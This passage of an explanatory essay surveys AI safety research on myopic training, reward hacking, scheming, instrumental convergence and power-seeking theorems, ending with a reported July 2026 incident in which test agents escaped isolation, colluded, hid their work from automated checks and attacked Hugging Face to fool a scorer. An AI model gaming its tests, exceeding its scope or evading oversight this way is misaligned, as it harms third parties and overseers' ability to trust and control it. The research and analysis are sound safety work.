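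*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA on the grid task with a trained model supplying the approval. In the original team's released results for a neural-network agent, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never cheated and did the intended thing 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. It had probably not learned the task, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original team used about a million. An agent that rarely achieves anything also rarely cheats, so the absence of cheating here isn't very informative.

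MONA also makes agents less capable. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37" from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it. MONA agents can still exceed human performance, because judging a step is easier than thinking of it, but they will miss good strategies that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems.

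For a single-pass engineer, MONA would remove the incentive to spoil one bridge to create later repair jobs. It wouldn't help with a flaw inside a single design, because it only breaks up schemes that need several steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but a complete machine design produced in one forward pass is one very large step. If a dangerous feature makes the design look better to the reviewers, myopic training will reward it.

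### Reinforcement on long tasks

Most developers want AI systems that can finish long pieces of work, which is the opposite of wanting myopia. The simplest reward for such work is a single point for complete success. *h1* (2025) analyses a case in which a checker gives the point only if every step up to a chosen horizon is correct. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it earns the point on 60% of ten-step tasks and 0.6% of hundred-step tasks. *h1* also allows for reliability to fall as the text gets longer, and assumes that practice on shorter tasks can't fix this.

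Rewards this rare make it hard to tell which steps deserve the credit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running language-model agents, gives the example of an agent that saves a note whose value depends on whichever later step uses it. One remedy is to score intermediate steps for promise and progress. If developers derive those scores from how past attempts ended, they reintroduce the long horizon, even though the method can look like MONA. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such scores for that reason.

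Training on a long task doesn't have to give a model a goal that extends beyond the task. A model that works through a hundred-step proof gets its reward when the proof is finished. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual way of describing language-model training as a sequence of decisions makes the problem so degenerate that it hardly needs reinforcement learning. When only the model's own text changes from step to step, the whole answer can be treated as one action with one grade. The horizon is longer when the reward depends on how other people or machines respond, as it would if a model ran a business for months and were rewarded for the profit.

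### Byrnes on the source of an AI's power

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, thinks the most capable systems will need that kind of training. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he starts from the fact that random actions never start a company or a new science, so if an AI does these things, something must explain how it chooses the right actions. He sees only two explanations that work in practice.

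One is consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning provide this, and he says they are ruthless by default because their purpose is to maximise a score by any available means. The other is imitation, in which an AI copies what skilled people do and is then about as ruthless as they are.

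Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. He concludes that either language models will remain imitators and some other kind of AI will become superintelligent, or someone will modify language models to use consequentialism fully, and he expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

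To support the claim about invention, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for thousands of years and opening it to find new sciences. Some process in the box must have selected which new ideas to keep. If the AIs kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so he argues that the selection must depend on what works. Over the centuries, that selection would dilute what the AIs had first learned from people.

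Victor Levoso objected in the comments that if language models did worse in the box than people would, this would only show that they were poor imitators, not that imitation can't work. A better imitator might learn the process by which people invent things. People in the box would invent by consequentialist methods, but their social instincts would keep most of them from being ruthless, and a good enough imitator could inherit both the methods and the instincts. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the way Joe changes during the month, at least not for a subject missing from its data. This reply is about what language models learn from their data, so it doesn't rule out the better imitator Levoso described. Still, Levoso guessed that developers would probably make ruthless consequentialists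 by accident anyway.

### How much reinforcement learning there is

Byrnes's claim about current models depends partly on how he measures their abilities. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributed 99% of those abilities to imitation and used a hard mathematical proof as an illustration. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10<sup>−50</sup>. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict human text, this might rise to 0.1%, and after reinforcement learning to 30%. If progress is measured in doublings of the probability, pretraining accounts for about 156 doublings and everything after it for about 8. Pretraining's share is therefore about 95% rather than 99%, though Byrnes says the numbers are partly made up.

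*LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) estimates that even if reinforcement learning took up half of all training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model gains. The paper also points out that models still reason in fairly readable language. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so if it had reshaped the models thoroughly, their written reasoning should have drifted towards gibberish.

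Nobody outside the companies seems to know the share of computation. Byrnes first wrote that he vaguely recalled a figure above 50%. He changed this to 20% after a commenter reported that an AI had guessed 20% from public information, but he still says the share could exceed half.

Several commenters doubted that counting information is the right test. One observed that a model's goals and habits of reasoning might take up far less information than the facts it knows, yet affect its safety far more. Byrnes largely agreed, but he thinks pretraining shapes goals too. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue "I'm cold" with a decision to put on a coat, and if it can use tools, those continuations become actions.

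Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Byrnes cites a study in which models without it, given up to a thousand tries, could usually solve the same problems as models with it. Another study found problems that the models without it never solved. Byrnes suspects that these problems were just long. A model with a 10% chance of getting each of 20 steps right will essentially never finish, but at 95% per step it will finish more than a third of the time, even though no single step is new to it. He warns that all these studies used older, open models, so their results may not hold for the best current ones.

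The share could grow slowly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much when it answers. He attributes the rapid gains up to 2025 to a very low starting point. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on this.

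The small share is not very reassuring, even if Byrnes is right about it. He thinks pretraining gives models some human niceness, and that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers dilutes this niceness because it rewards success by any means. He takes the lying and cheating that users report in recent models as a sign that a fairly small amount of such reinforcement learning is already enough to dilute it.

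Byrnes's argument is less clear about horizons. He says he would be happy to have ruthless consequentialist AIs design chips or play chess, so he accepts that ruthlessness can stay inside a narrow task. An AI that designs in a single pass, trained by reinforcement learning on stiffness and cost, would be ruthless about stiffness and cost. His argument leads to distant goals because he has in mind work such as running a company for years, where the reward lies far in the future. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning on finished designs would make an AI care what happens to them afterward.

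### Horizons that nobody asked for

A short training horizon removes the reward for long-term aims, but a network might acquire them another way. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they learn to predict one token at a time. They add that if developers give a model a character, the model may pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

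In *Optimization and goals*, Paul Christiano describes a more surprising way that training can produce a long horizon. He imagines an AI made of two functions. One updates a memory after each observation, and the other reads the memory and chooses an action. Training rewards each action only for how much people approve of it at that moment, so it doesn't push the second function to account for the future. But later actions depend on what the memory holds, so training shapes the first function to earn approval that comes much later, which requires it to predict what information will be useful.

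The AI's memories can't change what happens next while it trains on recorded observations, but they can once it is running. It might learn that when it forgets where something is, somebody reminds it. It might then store a false memory that its user asked it to write a fact down. Writing the fact down would lose some approval now, but having it on paper would earn more later. In Christiano's extreme version, which he calls facetious, it falsely remembers that the user asked for a new AI whose purpose is to maximise its future approval.

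Christiano considers training the memory only for its usefulness at the next step, but doubts this would produce a good memory. People could also approve each change to the memory, but then they would have to work out how the AI should store what it knows. A single-pass engineer that starts afresh with every specification has no such memory and so avoids this problem, but an agent that writes notes to itself could face it if training rewards the notes for the success of later steps.

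Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is about goals that reach past the end of the episode, which he defines as the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to do well. Training pushes a model only toward reward within the episode, and he thinks people often move too quickly from saying that a model wants this reward to saying that it wants reward for all time.

But several goals could earn the same reward. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The model's goal might become getting coins, anything made of gold, or the reward itself. Its goal might also be to have power after the episode, in which case it would collect coins because doing well in training helps it get that power. Carlsmith calls this last type of model a schemer. Developers can detect a general goal of getting gold by offering golden cupcakes that earn no reward, and then train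 it away. A schemer would pass this test by ignoring the cupcakes and collecting the coins.

In 2023, Carlsmith described much of the thinking about how reward-seeking models would behave in new situations as hazy speculation and called for experiments. The MONA results show that ordinary training produces schemes within an episode, but those episodes were short and the schemes did not extend beyond them. The cheating that Byrnes mentions also fits a model that pursues only its present reward. Better evidence of a longer horizon would be a model that gave up reward in the current episode for something it could get afterwards, or that changed its behaviour when it believed training was over.

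Cohen and Hutter's reply about inner agents is also relevant to a network that answers in one pass. Modeling what happens after the pass ends is useful to a component inside the pass only if it helps produce a better answer. It wouldn't help if a load simulation grades the network's designs. It would help if the grades depend on five years of a city's decisions, because the network would do better if it could predict how the city will react to a design. Such a network needn't have any goal beyond its grade, but it would have learned some of what it would need to know to pursue one.

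## Whether seeking power requires planning

Distant goals worry people because power helps with almost all of them. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An AI that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to collect stamps would both do better with more money and more computers, and neither could do anything after somebody had switched it off. As an argument about how AIs will behave, it has four steps:

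1. For a wide range of final goals, having power makes success more likely.
2. A capable AI has a final goal and tends to do whatever makes reaching it more likely.
3. So a wide range of capable AIs will tend to seek power.
4. Some of them will seek so much that, if they succeed, people will permanently lose control of the world.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that people often treat the claim about goals (step 1) and the claim about agents (step 3) as a single claim. The usual statement of the thesis, by Nick Bostrom in 2012, joins the two with the word "implying".

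The claim about goals would be true even if no AI ever noticed it. Extra money would help with almost any project, but the St. Gallen bridge network has no project and no way to find out that money is useful. Step 2 has to connect the usefulness of power to what the AI does, usually by assuming an agent that works out what would serve its goal. Thorstad notes that many versions of the argument assume roughly this kind of agent, one that has goals and optimises them, and that it may not be obvious that AIs will be like that.

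Thorstad's main concern is the jump to the last step. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Many people seek some power, but very few want to rule the world.

### Two senses of planning

Joe Carlsmith wrote a report in 2021 on the risk from power-seeking AI. He later discussed the role of planning in the report's argument with Ben, one of the report's reviewers. They used AlphaGo without its tree search as a test case.

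Ben didn't think AlphaGo without search could plan. A chess player who sees an obvious move can imagine how various games would go and find a better one, without any new training. AlphaGo without search plays the move its training has fixed, and it can't be run for longer to find a better one. Ben allowed that, on a looser notion of planning, a single pass might contain something roughly equivalent to a tree search, but he thought this would take a huge number of layers, far more than eight. Another participant thought Ben was overrating search, because the first few positions examined provide much of the benefit.

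Carlsmith's own notion was close to the looser one, and he named the two senses after himself and his reviewer. In "Joe-planning", a system runs something like simulations that help determine its output. In "Ben-planning", the simulations also improve the system's policy. One way to tell them apart is to give a system the same problem twice. A Ben-planner could do better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time, but a Joe-planner need not improve.

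By that test, a network with fixed weights and no memory between passes can't be a Ben-planner, whatever happens inside the pass, but it could be a Joe-planner. The 15-layer Leela chess network uses its prediction about the third move to choose the first, which seems to meet Carlsmith's definition in a small way. So a little Joe-planning doesn't take a huge number of layers, though a lot of it still might.

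Carlsmith thinks the instrumental convergence argument makes most sense for Joe-planners. He imagines a power-seeking AI as one that models the world to achieve its goal, notices that power would help, and acts on that. An AI could also pick up power-seeking reflexes in training, like the fixed responses of the Sphex wasp, and follow them without simulating anything. He accepts that this is possible but finds versions of the argument that rely on such reflexes less appealing.

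He thinks the argument doesn't need Ben-planning. Suppose a developer's early models simulate the world too crudely to detect any advantage in seeking power. The developer then trains a model with better simulations, and on some inputs that model detects the advantage and seeks power, without ever having had to improve its own policy after training.

Ben-planning does add a danger, because a system that changes its own policy without new data is more likely to do something unexpected. Some people also worry about AIs that become more capable as soon as somebody lets them search for longer. Carlsmith shares this worry but considers it separate from Ben-planning. A Joe-planner might have a search-depth setting that anyone can raise, while a Ben-planner's equivalent might be inside a network that nobody understands. An AI that solves engineering problems in a single pass has no such setting,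 since every pass has the same number of layers. This removes the danger of someone increasing the search depth, but the pass could still contain simulation.

### A theorem about keeping options open

The best-known mathematical result about power-seeking doesn't depend on planning in either sense. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, optimal policies tend to keep options open. Thorstad restates the theorem for the simple case in which each action always has the same result.

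Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or enter a workshop, where it can stay forever or move on to the roof, which it can never leave. We assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per step to the three states (off, workshop and roof) in every possible order. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, receiving a reward *r* on every step is worth *r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* + …, or 10*r*. If the workshop's reward is 1 and the roof's is 3, for example, spending one step in the workshop and then staying on the roof is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

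| Reward when off | Reward in workshop | Reward on roof | Value of switching off | Best value from workshop | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 20 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 19 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 30 | Workshop |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 28 | Workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 | Workshop |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 29 | Workshop |

Four of the six orders favour staying on. The theorem covers any choice between two regions that the robot can reach only through that choice, where the larger region contains a copy of the smaller. In such a choice, at least as many orders of the rewards favour the larger region as favour the smaller one, for every discount factor. Here, staying in the workshop forever is a copy of staying off forever, with only the place relabelled.

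"At least as many" allows for a tie. If γ is below 0.5, a robot with the rewards 2, 1 and 3 switches off, because the roof's reward comes a step later and is discounted too heavily to justify the wait. The count is then tied at three each. So the tendency to stay on depends on the horizon, and in this example a robot that counts only its next reward has no such tendency.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

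Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*(*s*) is the value of the best policy from that state, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there now, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. With γ at 0.9, being off has a power of 2 and the workshop has a power of about 2.67. A robot that is off gets whatever that state pays, which is 2 on average, while a robot in the workshop can choose the better of two places.

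The theorem doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its actions. The optimal policy in the last four rows begins with "enter the workshop", which the robot could store as one entry in a table. The theorem therefore applies to a network that acts in a single pass as well as to a planner, as long as the network's policy is optimal.

But the theorem gives no reason to expect power-seeking if an engineering network's episode ends when it returns a design, because each design then leads to its own ending and none leaves the network with more options than another. The theorem does give a reason if the network's rewards continue over many jobs, as they did for the network that designed a city's bridges year after year. A design that makes the city cancel the contract would then be a kind of shutdown.

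### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that AIs are likely to try to disempower people, which the argument requires. The theorem could help to show that an AI trying to do so would resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't argue for this at length. Power in their sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

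His next objection replaces the robot's single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep. It can move freely between these states but never leave them. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the robot could do in the workshop and on the roof, so by the same theorem, most ways of ordering the rewards favour Dreamland. If real AIs would behave like this, giving them a Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. But if they wouldn't, because any sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, then counting states doesn't tell us how agents will behave around shutdown either.

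Thorstad also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that would make him a criminal, without making him much more likely to commit a crime. The same may be true of an AI that learns its values from reasonably good training data.

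The Dreamland objection seems decisive against treating the count as a probability. A defender's best reply is probably to rely on training instead of counting. Training on long tasks favours staying on, because an agent that stops halfway never collects the reward for finishing. Such an agent wouldn't choose Dreamland, since counting sheep doesn't finish the task. Training also doesn't settle what goals a model has in situations it wasn't tested in, as in Carlsmith's gold coins example, and some of the goals that fit the training data would favour gaining resources. This reply makes it plausible that AIs trained on long tasks would avoid shutdown, but not that they would disempower humanity, so the objection that the theorem proves the wrong thing still stands.

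Thorstad doubts that training will go badly enough to close that gap, at least for language models, because they understand morality fairly well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. This shows that the model knew what was wrong with the plan. It doesn't show whether such knowledge restrains an AI in the middle of a hard task, but the events of July 2026 provide some evidence about that.

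### Motives about actions instead of outcomes

In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that developers can get most of what they want from AI without giving it long-term consequentialist motives of its own. The essay partly responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a large, strange mixture of preferences will have at least one that is open-ended, so it will always want a little more matter and energy.

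Carlsmith replies that one ambitious preference isn't enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. Its desire to try also has to outweigh its aversion to the methods involved, the risk of failure, and its satisfaction with the best outcome it could get without trying. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore these considerations only because they imagine an AI so dominant that taking over has almost no downside for it. He expects a takeover attempt to have larger downsides for the moderately capable AIs he most wants to use, whose options people can still restrict.

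The motives he would rely on apply to actions, not results. An agent with a rule against lying checks whether the statement it is about to make is a lie. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells, so it will refuse to lie now even if this leads it to tell five lies later. An AI that follows instructions could work the same way. It would check whether each action follows its instructions, and it would accept an order to shut down even though this would stop it from following further instructions.

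He thinks motives of this kind can be slightly wrong without causing disaster. Image classifiers don't recognise cats quite as people do, but they still label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly. Searching for the image that a classifier rates most catlike would be much riskier, because the search would exploit any difference between the classifier's concept of a cat and ours. A rule against going rogue is more like labelling photographs, since the AI only has to recognise bad options and reject them. Maximising an outcome over the long term is more like searching for the most catlike image, and it also gives the AI a reason to gain power.

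An AI that solves engineering problems in a single forward pass is an easy case for Carlsmith's argument. Its instructions are the specification, which it can follow without having preferences about what happens after it returns the design. His argument would also have to cover much harder cases, because people want AIs that can run a business or a research programme for years.

The best answer to Carlsmith's argument is that developers will give AIs long-term goals on purpose, because such goals are useful. He treats this as the most serious reason to expect AIs with such goals. But he points out that a goal spanning a few years is much less ambitious than a plan for all future galaxies, and that plenty of useful AIs, such as those that monitor other AIs, could do without either. An AI might also pursue a distant outcome only because it is following instructions, just as a virtuous person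 may work hard to save children because virtue requires it. Still, he concedes that some AIs will have at least some reason to seek power, and that their other motives will have to restrain them.

Those motives could fail in two main ways. The first, which Barnett and Gillen raised, is that an AI may get around a prohibition without breaking it. Developers can forbid more and more methods, but the AI may keep finding the nearest one they forgot to forbid. The second is that an aversion may be too weak. For example, an AI with some aversion to lying may still lie when the stakes are high enough. Making the prohibition absolute creates other problems, and Carlsmith expects that an AI with too strong an aversion would become too cautious to be useful.

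He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that some balance will work, particularly if future AIs follow instructions about as reliably as chatbots did when he wrote the essay. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to keep smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic and spoke only for himself.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

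In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators study the incident, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

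The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved in the required way, and had already worked out how to produce the right answers without solving them. But they believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. (An AI classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.) OpenAI wasn't actually using a scorer that checked the method, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

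This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Passing a test is a modest goal, but 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in gaining access or shared infrastructure that might be useful. Often they had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something. They also reasoned about what would serve their goal before acting. This fits Carlsmith's picture of an AI that notices the advantages of power better than it fits a reflex.

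The agents' goals didn't reach very far ahead. Some agents ran for days, and some passed their work on to others as their own runs were ending. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account, describes projects that lasted several agent "lifetimes", but these projects were still about the scorer. The agents put a lot of work into disguising what they had done, almost all of it aimed at the scorer and at automated security checks. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. Cotra writes that the agents weren't trying very hard to "play the long game", though she thinks they easily could have if they had focused on fooling human investigators.

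The agents' willingness to help each other is harder to explain as a wish to pass. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. This comes close to giving up reward in the current episode for something beyond it. However, several of these agents already thought they had little chance of passing, and the agents they helped were taking the same test at the same time. One researcher also told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this behavior.

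Findings by Wijk and colleagues count against Thorstad's point about moral understanding. Agents often recognised that their actions were outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether they were ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing it anyway, and concluded that it should continue. A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would have been social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. The agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto. These agents had some aversion to wrongdoing, as Carlsmith would want, but in most of them it was too weak or covered too few methods.

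Cotra thinks the episode was more than halfway from the cheating that developers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and she worries that a similar jump could produce agents that try to stay hidden inside an AI company. A reader of her post suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete a task. Both could be right, because instrumental convergence is about what an AI will do to achieve an ordinary goal.

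The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators examined behaviour only up to 13 July and didn't look into how training had produced it. Many of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended abruptly on 12 July, so nobody knows what the agents in those runs would have done with more time.

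None of this is evidence about what happens inside a single forward pass, because the agents reasoned over an enormous number of passes, reading the results of their actions and changing course. Their transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens.
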